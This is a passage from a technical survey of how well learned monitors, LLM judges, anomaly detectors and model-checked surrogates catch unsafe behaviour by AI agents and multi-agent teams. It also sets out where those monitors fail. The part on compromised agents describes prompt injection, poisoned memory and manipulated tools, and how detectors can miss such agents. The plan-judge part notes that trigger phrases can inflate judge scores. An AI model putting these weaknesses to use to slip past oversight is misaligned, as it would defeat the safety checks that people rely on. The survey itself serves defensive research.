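By default, the network classifies a state as positive if its score is at least 0.5. Phan and colleagues lowered this threshold to reduce misses, but this also increased false alarms.

Phan and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates, to search for states where a network's output was furthest from the truth. They added the misses it found to the training data, retrained the network and searched again. For the neuron, the quadcopter and the helicopter, the number of misses found fell from hundreds or thousands to zero within 5 to 10 rounds. For the powertrain, the search found about 70 misses per round throughout 150 rounds.

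The extra false alarms in the table follow from the published accuracies and error shares.

| System and method | Misses per 10,000 states | Extra false alarms per 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, threshold 0.06 | from 10 to 0 | about 47 |
| Quadcopter, threshold 0.16 | from 4 to 0 | about 16 |
| Powertrain, threshold 0.34 | from 33 to 21 | about 22 |
| Powertrain, 150 rounds of retraining | from 33 to 15 | 241 |

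On the powertrain, lowering the threshold added about two false alarms for each miss it removed, while retraining added about 13. Retraining removed more misses, but 15 of the original 33 misses per 10,000 states remained after 150 rounds.

Phan and colleagues prove that retraining eventually removes all misses, but only if the search always finds a miss when one exists and the network learns every positive example it is given. Neither condition is easy to guarantee, and a search that finds no misses may have overlooked some.

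### Passing uncertain cases to an exact check

Predictive monitoring forecasts violations while a system runs, so that a failsafe controller can take over in time. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) explains that model checking at every moment would give a precise forecast but is generally too slow. A learned classifier is fast enough, and a reject option lets it withhold verdicts that are likely to be wrong. The system can then send those cases to a slower exact check.

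In the earlier *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) gave the monitor only noisy and mostly incomplete measurements. For a helicopter model with 28 variables, the monitor received only the altitude. In the better of two designs, one network reconstructs the recent states from the measurements and a second network classifies them.

The reject option uses conformal prediction, which compares each new case with held-out examples. The comparison gives two numbers, one for how clearly the chosen verdict beats the alternative and one for how typical the case is of that verdict. A simple classifier, trained on cases the monitor got right and wrong, uses these numbers to decide whether to reject the verdict. The table gives results for five of the six systems, each with 10,000 test sequences.

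| System | Misses before rejection | Misses left after rejection | Share of all cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 91 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Three water tanks | 56 | 4 | 10.5% |
| Enzyme model | 52 | 0 | 6.1% |
| Coupled oscillators | 17 | 0 | 3.5% |
| Helicopter | 8 | 0 | 4.0% |

The monitor rejected about 9% of cases on average across the six systems. One round of retraining on uncertain cases reduced this to 6%, with 6 misses left on the pendulum and 5 on the water tanks. In the remaining misses, the monitor was wrong but the reject rule accepted its prediction, so the case never reached the exact check.

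Rejected cases go to the exact check, so the rejection rate limits the speedup. If 9% of cases are rejected, the combination takes on average at least 9% as long as exact checking alone, so it is at most about 11 times faster. At 6%, the limit is about 17 times. The exact check must also finish before the violation happens. If it cannot, the safe course is to treat every rejected case as dangerous, although most rejected verdicts are right. On the pendulum, the monitor rejected about 1,000 verdicts, and 144 of them were wrong.

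Some exact monitors are fast enough to need no learned substitute. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes one that follows a formal model of a rover's mission and reports a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. Over 27 runs, this monitor took 1.84 milliseconds per event. The learned monitor of Cairoli and colleagues gives a verdict in under a microsecond but needs another 0.3 to 2 milliseconds to assess how reliable that verdict is. The two ran on different systems, but the comparison suggests that a learned monitor is worthwhile only where the exact check is much slower than the rover's. For language-model agents, *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a learned Markov chain to estimate the chance of a future violation.

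### Language models as judges of plans

A language-model agent's situation is mostly text, so another language model is an obvious choice of verifier. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, using 100 recordings of people doing household tasks, with 1,408 actions in total. A judge model marks actions that should be removed and notes any that are missing, and a planner model revises the plan accordingly. The two repeat this until the judge flags no problems or five rounds have passed.

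Hariharan and colleagues treat an error in the plan as the positive class, so the miss rate is 100% minus the recall. They summarise their results as up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but these figures come from different judges. For each judge, the table gives the result with the planner that produced the highest recall.

| Judge | Planner | Errors missed | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
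| GPT o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 1% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 | 19% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 0% |

A simple rule-based program missed 78% of the errors. The last column gives the share of flags that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct actions that were flagged.

Repeated rounds raised the share of errors that Gemini 2.5 caught from 74% in a single pass to 87% on average, but DeepSeek-R1 did not improve. The process reached its final plan within three rounds in 96.5% of cases, but a lack of objections is weak evidence that the plan is correct. DeepSeek-R1 stopped objecting when roughly a third of the errors had gone unflagged.

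The errors were redundant, contradictory or missing steps, such as switching off a microwave that was never on. They were not safety violations, so the miss rates may not carry over to dangerous plans. The judges were good at catching obvious contradictions but weaker when an action made sense only because of a much later one. For example, they missed objects that someone picked up long before using them, and one judge flagged a second plate when the task was to set a table. Many safety violations also depend on steps that are far apart, as when an agent acts on something it read much earlier.

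Newer models probably miss less. In the test by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted only 0.5% of invalid plans, although those plans were apparently simple. Dantas and colleagues rate the household study at high risk of bias and note that such judges offer no formal guarantee of soundness. People also had to decide which actions were unnecessary, and they could reasonably disagree.

Hariharan and colleagues cite research in which short trigger phrases raised language-model judges' scores. An attacker who can insert text into a plan could try the same, so a miss rate measured on ordinary plans may not hold for manipulated ones.

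### Finding the compromised agent in a team

One agent's error can spread to the rest of its team. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single attacked agent can insert a fabricated intermediate result that leads the others to a harmful conclusion. An attacker can take control of an agent through instructions hidden in its input, false entries in its memory or a manipulated tool.

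Graph-based detectors represent the team as a network in which each agent is a node and each link shows who receives whose messages. G-Safeguard, an early detector of this kind, learns from examples in which people have labelled the compromised agents. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, wanted to do without such labels. Their detector works as follows:

1. A language encoder turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers.
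2. The detector combines this list with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team.
3. In training, it sees only normal conversations. It adds random noise to some agents' numbers and learns to separate those agents from the rest.
4. In use, it gives each agent a score for how much it differs from the others, and cuts the three highest-scoring agents off from the team.

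In the main tests, exactly three agents were compromised and the detector flagged exactly three, so for each compromised agent it missed, it wrongly flagged an honest one. Miao and colleagues measure detection by AUC, for which guessing gives 50%. Their figures for memory attacks are consistent with 60 runs of eight-agent teams and an AUC calculated from the three flags alone. The AUC would then be the average of the share of compromised agents flagged and the share of honest agents not flagged. One miss per run would give (2/3 + 4/5) / 2 = 73.3%. The miss rates in the table are estimates based on these assumptions.

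| Detector | Attacks seen in training | AUC on memory attacks | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | memory attacks | 94–96% | 4–8% |
| G-Safeguard | prompt injection only | 60–64% | 45–51% |
| BlindGuard | none | 73–79% | 27–33% |
| Random flags | none | 50% | 62.5% |

G-Safeguard is excellent at detecting the attacks it was trained on, but misses about half of the compromised agents when the attack is new. BlindGuard misses fewer under the new attack, but still more than a quarter. These tests used a new attack but not a new team of agents, whose roles and ordinary conversations would also differ.

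The fixed number of flags makes the task easier than it would be in practice. A detector that always flags three agents would cut off three honest agents in a team that nobody has attacked, and would miss at least one compromised agent in a team with four.

Attacks can also succeed when the detector finds every compromised agent. G-Safeguard identified all the agents compromised by prompt injection in a chain-shaped team, but the attack success rate after three rounds was still 19%, compared with 42% without a defence. That 19% may include errors that spread before the detector acted and questions that the honest agents would have answered wrongly anyway.

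Both detectors reduce an agent's whole reply to one list of numbers, so the rest of the reply can hide a harmful instruction that is only a few words long. XG-Guard, a detector by Pan and colleagues, addresses this by also scoring individual word fragments, so it can show which words made an agent look suspicious.

BlindGuard and XG-Guard both look for agents that differ from the rest, which works only while most of the team is honest. If most agents have adopted a false result, the one that still disagrees will look abnormal, and the detector may cut off the only agent that is right.

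### Locating faults in recorded runs

Trace-based verifiers read the record of a run to determine what went wrong and where. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests language models on 275 traces from five multi-agent systems, with ten types of fault. In their first answer, the models identified the right type at most 24.8% of the time, the right component at most 31%, and both at most 22%. These results show that such models cannot yet be relied on to choose which agent to stop. The results are not miss rates, because a model can notice that something is wrong and still misidentify the fault.

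Another benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *FALAT* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a method for tracing failures, reports that people have labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Because every run failed, the benchmark can measure how well a verifier locates faults, but not how often it wrongly flags a successful run.

The labels may also mark a step that comes too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failures of multi-agent systems and finds that faults enter early, often before the step that people labelled decisive. A verifier trained to recognise the labelled step could therefore learn to react after the fault has entered.

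In most of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence that would have justified stopping, but it went unused. The faulty state was detected in only a third of the runs, and detection never led to its removal. Better detection would therefore achieve little unless it also triggered a repair. The study concludes that the most useful controls read evidence the working agent ignored, fix the terms of the task at the start and recheck the agent's beliefs against the environment.

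### Harms that no single agent's record reveals

Some harms arise only when individually acceptable actions are combined. *SentinelAgent* (2025) lists collusion and poor coordination among the risks of agent teams, and argues that input and output filters only partly protect against failures of the whole system. The table gives five examples of such harms, the last two of which are invented.

| Harm | What each agent does | What happens together |
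|---|---|---|
| Race | finds the lock free, takes it and deploys | two agents deploy at once |
| Stale data | books the travel date it read | the user has since changed the date |
| Deadlock | waits for a resource, as the protocol requires | every agent waits for another |
| Exceeded total | approves a $400 refund, below the $500 limit for human review | ten agents refund the same customer $4,000 |
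| Divided leak | one summarises a confidential file for a colleague, who emails the notes to a client | confidential information leaves the company |

A verifier that reads one agent's record at a time cannot reliably detect these harms. In the flawed lock, A's record is the same whether or not B deploys at the same moment, because in both cases A finds the lock free, takes it and deploys. The verifier must give both cases the same verdict, so it either misses the collision or raises a false alarm on a normal deployment. Detectors that look for unusual messages have a similar problem, because both agents' messages may be ordinary.

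The verifier needs a joint record of events across agents, in the order they happened. SentinelAgent builds a graph of the agents' interactions and looks for anomalies in single agents, in the links between them and along whole paths. A path from a confidential file through two agents to an outside address could reveal a leak, even if each step is permitted.

With a joint record, ordinary programs can detect some of these harms without a learned verifier. Counting how many agents are deploying will detect every collision in the record, and keeping a running total will catch the excessive refunds. Learned detectors are more useful for collusion and divided leaks, where nobody can list all the forbidden combinations in advance. Measuring the detectors' miss rate requires complete team runs labelled by the joint outcome, because single-agent traces contain no examples of these harms.

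## Learned models that are then model checked

One can learn a surrogate model of the agents and run an exact checker on it, instead of training a classifier to give the verdict. Any error in the verdict then comes from the learned model. The check misses a violation if the real agents can do something dangerous that the model omits or gives too low a probability. The reliability of the verdict therefore depends on how far the model can differ from the agents and how much that difference can change the verdict.

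### Copying neural policies into decision trees

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies this approach to teams of three, five and seven simulated drones. The drones have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell, and it sends one of 128 codes to every drone within eight cells. Two drones collide if they occupy the same cell.

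A recurrent neural network controls each drone, and its memory rules out querying it once at every state. Farooq and Iqbal instead copied each network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action:

1. They recorded 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes flown by the trained networks.
2. They described each situation by up to 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the number of drones in range and the codes received.
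3. A standard algorithm built a tree for each drone that reproduces as many of the recorded decisions as possible. The trees are up to 15 questions deep and contain about 1,800 questions each.
4. They compared the trees with the networks on 20,000 further decisions.

A tree's *fidelity* is the share of decisions on which it chooses the same action as the network. With five drones, fidelity was 97.9% when the trees used the designed features, but only 78.2% when they used the drones' raw measurements.

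Farooq and Iqbal also trained two other kinds of team, whose drones exchange lists of continuous numbers instead of fixed codes. These teams completed about as many missions, but their trees reached a fidelity of only 86.3% and 84.7%, and checking them took about three hours instead of 52 minutes. Designers can therefore make a team easier to check by limiting the messages its agents can send each other.

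### Checking the drones in pairs

A translator turns the trees into input for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker similar to Storm. The translator converts every question in the trees into a comparison of whole numbers, so "is the distance at most 3.5?" becomes "is the squared distance at most 12?". The drones start in random cells. Where a tree's action matched the network's only some of the time, the model takes a different action at random, as often as the two disagreed. The result is a Markov chain, and PRISM computes the chance of a collision in it.

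A chain for a whole team quickly becomes too large, so Farooq and Iqbal checked two drones at a time. A team has a collision only if some pair collides, which gives

`P(any collision) ≤ sum over all pairs of P(this pair collides)`

This inequality, the union bound, holds whether or not collisions between different pairs are independent. But the two drones in a pair also react to the rest of the team. Farooq and Iqbal replaced the other drones with a random process whose probabilities they estimated from another 1,000 episodes. Assume-guarantee reasoning would require a proof that the real drones behave as this process does, and Farooq and Iqbal did not provide one.

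| Drones | Pairs | Fidelity | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.2% | 142,000 | 18 min | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 10 | 97.9% | 1.28 million | 52 min | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 21 | 96.8% | 9.87 million | 3 h 46 min | 12.4 GB |

The reported state counts look too low for the published description of the model. Farooq and Iqbal give about 160,000 reachable states for each pair of drones. Two drones on a grid of 400 cells can start in 400 × 400 = 160,000 ways, and the model is also supposed to record the time step, the messages and the captured targets, so a full model of one pair should have many times more states. Either PRISM checked simpler models than those described, or the counts leave something out.

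The team of five drones met the limits for all five safety properties. Its estimated chance of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. It failed 2 of the 18 properties, both about performance. For example, it captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, when the requirement was 50%.

The 1% limit has a weak basis. Farooq and Iqbal cite a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, but the FAA describes the current version as non-mandatory advice to help pilots see and avoid other aircraft.

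### From the trees back to the networks

The 0.3% applies to the trees rather than the networks that fly the drones, so Farooq and Iqbal also ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of these episodes. The drones left the permitted area in 1.8%, compared with 2.1% in the model, and kept their minimum distance in 97.8%, compared with 97.2%. The model slightly overestimated the risk in all three cases, but the method doesn't ensure that it will always do so.

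The simulation is good evidence about the networks, but it also makes the model check partly redundant. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes already suggest a rate well below 1%, without any trees or model checker. The check would be most useful for events too rare to show up in a simulation, but for those events a simulation can't confirm that the trees and the networks behave alike.

A mathematical bound could close this gap. Imagine that a tree and a network each control a copy of the same drone, with the same start and the same chance events. As long as they choose the same actions, the two copies stay in the same state. If the network's copy collides, then either the tree's copy collides too or the two have disagreed at some step. If they disagree on a share ε of decisions and an episode has H steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most H × ε. Therefore

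`true risk ≤ checked risk + H × ε`

With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the last term is 4.2, which is the average number of disagreements per episode. It is useless as an upper bound on a probability, because no probability can exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on the simulation instead.

For the bound to support the 1% limit, H × ε could be at most 0.7%, because the checked risk is already 0.3%. The disagreement rate would have to fall by a factor of 600, to 0.0035%, or about one decision in 29,000. The 20,000 test decisions would be too few to measure a rate that low.

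The requirement is even stricter for a team, because fidelity refers to one drone's decisions, while a deviation by any drone can change the course of the episode. With five drones, the last term grows to 21 and the permitted disagreement falls to 0.0007%.

The bound is weak because it counts every disagreement as a collision. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone. Counting only those would reduce the 4.2 to about 0.29, which still allows a collision risk of almost 30%. The smaller bound would also be unsound, because a disagreement far from any other drone can send a drone to a place where it later collides.

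Fidelity is an average over the situations the networks usually encounter, so it is a poor measure of safety. A tree with 97.9% fidelity might be wrong in the rare situations that lead to collisions, and a tree with much lower fidelity might be safe if it differs from the network only in which harmless move it chooses.

One way to avoid the problem is to fly the drones with the trees instead of the networks. The model's collision estimate was 0.25% without the random deviations that represent the trees' disagreement with the networks. Performance might drop only modestly, since the networks captured all three targets in 48.2% of simulated episodes, compared with 43.8% for the trees in the model.

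The result would still apply only to drones that move from cell to cell in fixed time steps. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues show in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that the safety of systems controlled by decision trees is undecidable in general, even when the systems obey the simplest laws of motion. Over a limited time the problem is PSPACE-complete, and bounded model checking can solve it for systems that move in steps. This method can also be applied to other systems by dividing continuous time into steps, but the guarantee is then weaker.

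### Errors in the stand-in for the other drones

The random process that replaces the other drones is a second source of error, which fidelity doesn't measure. Farooq and Iqbal sorted these drones' situations into 48 types by grid region, number of neighbours and distance. Their episodes covered 44 of the types, with a median of 87 samples per type. Halving the number of episodes shifted the collision estimate by 0.08 percentage points.

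They treat this shift as the largest possible error for one pair and multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven, which gives 1.68 percentage points. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, and adding the 0.41% they calculated for seven drones brings the total to about 2.1%, yet they conclude that the total risk remains well below the limit. For the ten pairs in a team of five, the same calculation gives 0.8 points of error and a total of 1.1%, also over the limit.

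The true error may be much smaller. The shift of 0.08 points seems to refer to the estimate for the whole team, so counting it once per pair probably exaggerates it. The pairwise estimates also agree well with other results. A team of three was small enough to check directly, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the pairs. For seven drones, simulation gave 0.38%, compared with 0.41% from the pairs. But the shift from halving the data is not an upper limit on the error, so none of this establishes a worst case.

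Farooq and Iqbal propose fixing this with an interval Markov chain, which gives each probability as a range, such as 0.91 to 0.95, instead of a single number. The checker searches these ranges for the values that make a collision most likely. If every range contains the correct value, the result is an upper bound on the model's collision probability. Farooq and Iqbal expect the collision estimate for five drones to rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still under the limit, and the check to take two to three times as long.

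This forecast looks optimistic because it assumes 99% confidence intervals that are 0.03 to 0.05 wide. With 87 samples, the standard method they name gives an interval about 0.06 wide even for an action that never occurred, and almost 0.3 wide for one that occurred half the time. All the intervals also have to be right at once. With one 99% interval for each of the 44 types, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 36% if the errors are independent.

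Intervals account for having too few samples, but not for differences within a type of situation. Suppose the drones move left in 94% of the situations of one type. More data would narrow the interval around 94%, but the network controlling a drone might still move it right whenever it is in one particular cell. A model that stores only one interval for the whole type cannot represent this.

### Markov chains learned from an agent's traces

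The drone study starts from networks that its authors trained and could copy. The users of a language-model agent often have only records of what it did. Among the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only *ProbGuard* rests on a probabilistic model. It works as follows:

1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
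2. The tool counts how often each state follows each other state in recorded runs. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps from the first state, which gives a probability of about 17%.
3. It adds one to the count of every step that the experts consider possible, so that steps missing from the records don't get a probability of zero.
4. PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state onwards.
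5. While the agent runs, the tool looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a chosen threshold.

The third step helps with dangers that the records happen not to contain, such as the state (seen, seen) in the flawed deployment lock. The added count gives the step into that state a small probability if the model includes it, but the size of that probability is arbitrary. If a state has 8 possible successors and appears 10 times in the records, each unseen successor gets 1/18, or 5.6%.

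The developers tested the tool on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. When the tool intervened, it either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
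| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented almost all unsafe runs but also more than four-fifths of the completions. Warning the agent kept most of the completions but did not prevent about a third of the unsafe runs.

The developers also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The tool predicted the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios, with up to 38.7 seconds' notice. That figure comes from a threshold of 0.7, at which the tool also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.5 it raised one on 75% of safe drives, and at 0.3 it raised none, but one of its warnings came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. A single calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, so it is generous to count that warning as a successful prediction.

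### How many traces a guarantee needs

*ProbGuard* includes a theorem that, with enough traces, the estimated probability of staying safe lies within a margin ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the driving models need 185 to 1,016 traces, and the household models need 530 to 100,000. The experiments used 30 traces per scenario or task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, as the developers acknowledge.

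The figure of 185 matches a standard formula for estimating a single probability from samples, n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). By this formula, 30 traces give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A margin of 0.1 points, which would be more useful for checking a 1% limit, requires about 1.8 million traces.

Some household models need many more traces because small errors in single steps can cause a large error in the overall probability. The developers measure this amplification with a conditioning number, and the required number of traces grows with its square. The conditioning number was between 1 and 481 for the household tasks, but between 10 million and 100 million for driving. A car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps and moves to another with a probability below 1 in 100,000, so a tiny error in that probability can double the estimated rate at which danger arises.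 For driving, the developers therefore left out the added counts and accepted a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property.

More traces cannot make up for badly chosen states. In one of the developers' examples, the agent must not leave the kitchen for 10 minutes or more while the stove is on. The model records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the 10 minutes have passed. An agent that left one minute ago is then in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so the model gives both the same probability of staying safe. This violates the theorem's assumption that the state contains everything relevant to the future.

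The developers recorded the traces before the monitor was in use, so the chain describes an agent that receives no warnings. The agent may behave differently once a warning enters its prompt, and the chain may then no longer describe it.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a tool that keeps updating its model while the agent works. It learns a Markov decision process instead of a Markov chain, so the model doesn't fix how the agent chooses between actions. The model checker Storm then recomputes quantities such as the maximum probability of success, and the tool alerts a person if a value crosses a threshold.

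That highest probability assumes the agent always makes the best choices, so it is an optimistic forecast of success. For a harmful outcome, the highest probability is cautious because it assumes the worst choices.

Koohestani demonstrated the tool on RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. The demonstration shows that the approach can run, but Koohestani gives no error bound or measured accuracy. Continual updating helps if the agent's behaviour drifts, but new kinds of behaviour have the fewest observations. For example, after three successes in three attempts, an action's observed failure rate is zero, even if the action can fail.

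Both tools require people to define the states by hand, and neither has a published test on a team of cooperating agents. Koohestani leaves such teams to future work. The state explosion would probably return with them. The published response times for *ProbGuard* stop at 32 states, the number of combinations of five yes-or-no facts. Ten agents with three such facts each would have 2^30, or about a billion, possible states.

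### Bounding what the model leaves out

The error is easier to bound if the model's probabilities come directly from the network. A language model generates text one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, use these probabilities to build a Markov chain whose states are the partial outputs. They can't follow every continuation, so they cut off any token with a probability below 0.5%, any path with a total probability below 0.01% and any output longer than 20 tokens. The chain records how much probability they removed.

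Every path that remains is one the network can really produce, with its true probability. The only unknown is what would have happened on the removed paths. In the worst case, either all of them have the property in question or none do, so

`checked probability ≤ true probability ≤ checked probability + removed probability`

Spieker and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 network that plans how to manufacture a part. They checked eight versions of the network, each trained on a different share of the data. The table gives average probabilities that the network produces a valid plan.

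| Data used for training | Test accuracy | Checked probability | Range for the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.128 to 0.991 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.907 to 1 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 0.974 to 1 |

The last two versions have the same test accuracy, but the chain shows that one puts more of its probability on valid plans. This matters if the user samples plans at random instead of always taking the most probable token. For the version trained on 1% of the data, the range is too wide to be useful.

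For a safety property, the upper end of the range matters most. A plan should shape the part, then refine it, and finish the surface last. In the versions trained on at least 10% of the data, no remaining path violates this order. Spieker and colleagues warn that the removed paths may still contain violations, but their inequality limits the risk to the removed probability, which averages 2.6% for the best-trained version.

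A 1% limit would therefore remain unproven for an average part. Spieker and colleagues tried to narrow the range by restoring the branches that mattered most. On a sample of 50 parts, five rounds reduced the median removed probability from 2.7% to 2.1%. Much stricter cut-offs still left about 1.9%, because the network spreads some of its probability over many unlikely outputs.

The method also worked on a larger network, with 87 million parameters, that writes chemical formulas as text. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about eight minutes to build and 43 seconds to check. Current language models are thousands of times larger, and an agent's plan can run to thousands of tokens. If the cut-offs removed only 0.1% of the probability at each token, 63% would be gone after 1,000 tokens, and the range would be almost useless. The method also needs access to the token probabilities,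 and Spieker and colleagues applied it to single networks, not to agents that respond to each other.

### Which guarantees survive the learning step

Unlike the removed probability, which is known exactly, the error of a trained surrogate has to be measured. In *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, Esposito and Picchiami trained a surrogate for a simulated water pump on 1,000 simulations, then measured an average relative error of 1.1% on about 4,500 more. The final result cannot be more precise than this error, so the method rejects a surrogate whose error exceeds the precision the user asked for. The whole process took 32 minutes, compared with six hours for simulation alone. But the result concerns the average deviation of the water level, and a surrogate that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the rare runs in which a tank overflows.

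| Source | How the model arises | Limit on the error from learning | Value in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farooq and Iqbal | trees copied from networks | steps × disagreement | 4.2, so no limit |
| *ProbGuard* | counts from traces | sampling theorem, if the states are adequate | too few traces to apply |
| Koohestani | counts updated during use | none | not measured |
| Esposito and Picchiami | surrogate fitted to simulations | error measured on new simulations | about 1.8% on an average |
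| Spieker and colleagues | the network's own probabilities | removed probability | 2.6% for the best version |

Only the method of Spieker and colleagues gives a sound bound for the network itself, because it does not replace the network with a learned model. The sampling theorem and the pump method can each give a statistical guarantee that holds with a stated confidence, but only for the kinds of runs sampled. An attacker or a new environment can produce other kinds of runs.

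A counterexample found in a learned model is easier to confirm in the original system than a verdict of "safe". If the checker finds a collision between two agents controlled by learned trees, engineers can replay the situation with the original networks and see whether the agents still collide. In the chains built by Spieker and colleagues, the network can produce every violating path, so no replay is necessary. A chain learned from traces can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, so the checker may report a path that no real run follows. Replaying exposes these false alarms, but it can't reveal violations that are missing from the learned model.

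The error rate of a system with several learned parts also depends on how their errors are correlated. Suppose a leak gets through only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5% of leaks. Then 0.25% of leaks get through if the detectors' errors are independent, but 5% do if they miss the same ones. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a security policy, and these hold however such errors are correlated. On standard tests with agents that use tools and command lines, their method gave a better balance of security and usefulness than earlier methods. The bounds still depend on the error rates people supply for each detector.

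## Learned proposals confirmed by an exact check

An exact checker that works on a learned model never examines what that model leaves out. To avoid this, one can keep the full model and use learning only to propose a proof, a simplification of the model or a strategy for the agents. The checker then confirms or rejects the proposal. A bad proposal wastes time, but it cannot make an unsafe model pass.

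This division of labour works because checking a proof of safety is usually much easier than finding one. A program has to reason about runs of any length to find a proof, but it only has to examine single steps to check it.

### Three conditions that imply safety

A set of states I is an invariant that proves safety if it meets three conditions:

- `Init(s) → I(s)`: every initial state is in I.
- `I(s) ∧ Step(s, t) → I(t)`: no step leads from a state in I to a state outside it.
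- `I(s) → Safe(s)`: no state in I is unsafe.

These conditions are enough to prove the model safe. Every run starts in an initial state, which is in I, and no step leaves I. By induction, every state of the run is in I, and no state in I is unsafe.

Suppose the model has a run that ends in an unsafe state. If a set contains the start of this run but not its end, some step of the run leaves the set, which violates the second condition. No set can therefore meet all three conditions. Barring bugs in the checker itself, the check rejects every invariant proposed for an unsafe model, whether the proposal comes from an expert, a badly trained network or an attacker.

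If I is a Boolean formula, a SAT solver can test each condition by searching for a state or a single step that breaks it. This task is coNP-complete, about as hard as showing that a Boolean formula has no solution. Model checking the same compact description is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is harder. The advantage disappears for systems whose invariants are all enormous, because the solver then has to process an enormous formula.

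### An invariant for the repaired lock

For the repaired deployment lock, "at most one agent is deploying" was an invariant on its own, because the model counted the lock as busy whenever an agent was deploying. In real software, the lock is usually a separate variable that programs set and clear. With this variable in the model, the agents' steps stay the same, except that taking the lock also sets the variable to busy and releasing the lock sets it back to free. At the start, every agent is idle and the lock is free.

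The table shows what happens to three proposals.

| Proposed invariant | Result | Step that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one agent is deploying | fails | A is deploying but the lock is free, so B takes it and deploys too |
| At most one agent is deploying, and nobody is deploying while the lock is free | passes | none |
| The same, and the lock is free whenever some agent is in *seen* | fails | A and B are both in *seen*, and A takes the lock |

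The agents can never reach a state in which A is deploying while the lock is free. But the check covers every state in the proposed set, and "at most one agent is deploying" allows this state. The property is therefore too weak to pass the check, even though it is true.

Adding the condition "nobody is deploying while the lock is free" repairs the proof. Reading changes neither the lock nor the number of deploying agents. An agent can take the lock only when it is free, so nobody was deploying before, and exactly one agent is deploying afterwards. When that agent releases the lock, nobody is deploying. The proof holds for any number of agents because no step depends on how many there are.

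The last proposal fails for a different reason. Two agents can both see that the lock is free before one of them takes it, so the added claim is false even though the lock is safe. A rejected proposal is therefore not evidence that the model is unsafe.

For the flawed lock, no proposal can pass, since it has a real run that ends in a collision.

### Neural networks as proofs

An invariant cannot prove a liveness property, such as "an agent that waits for the lock eventually deploys", which requires showing that the waiting cannot go on forever. A ranking function shows this by giving each state a whole number that works like a countdown.

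As in ordinary LTL checking, the system is combined with a Büchi automaton so that only violating runs pass through accepting states infinitely often. The ranking function must never rise, and it must fall by at least one on every step out of an accepting state. In a finite system the function has a lowest value, so it cannot fall forever. Every run therefore passes through accepting states only finitely many times, and the property holds.

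Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, trained small neural networks to act as ranking functions for hardware designs. One of their examples is a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties and fills again. To prove that it keeps becoming full, the network outputs 8 when the buffer is empty and about to fill, 7 when it holds one packet, and so on down to 1 when it is full. They obtain such a network in five steps:

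1. They simulate the combined system from random states and record pairs of successive states.
2. They train the network until its output obeys the ranking rules on every recorded pair. A small remaining error is not acceptable, because it means that some recorded step breaks the rules.
3. They round the network's parameters so that it uses only whole-number arithmetic.
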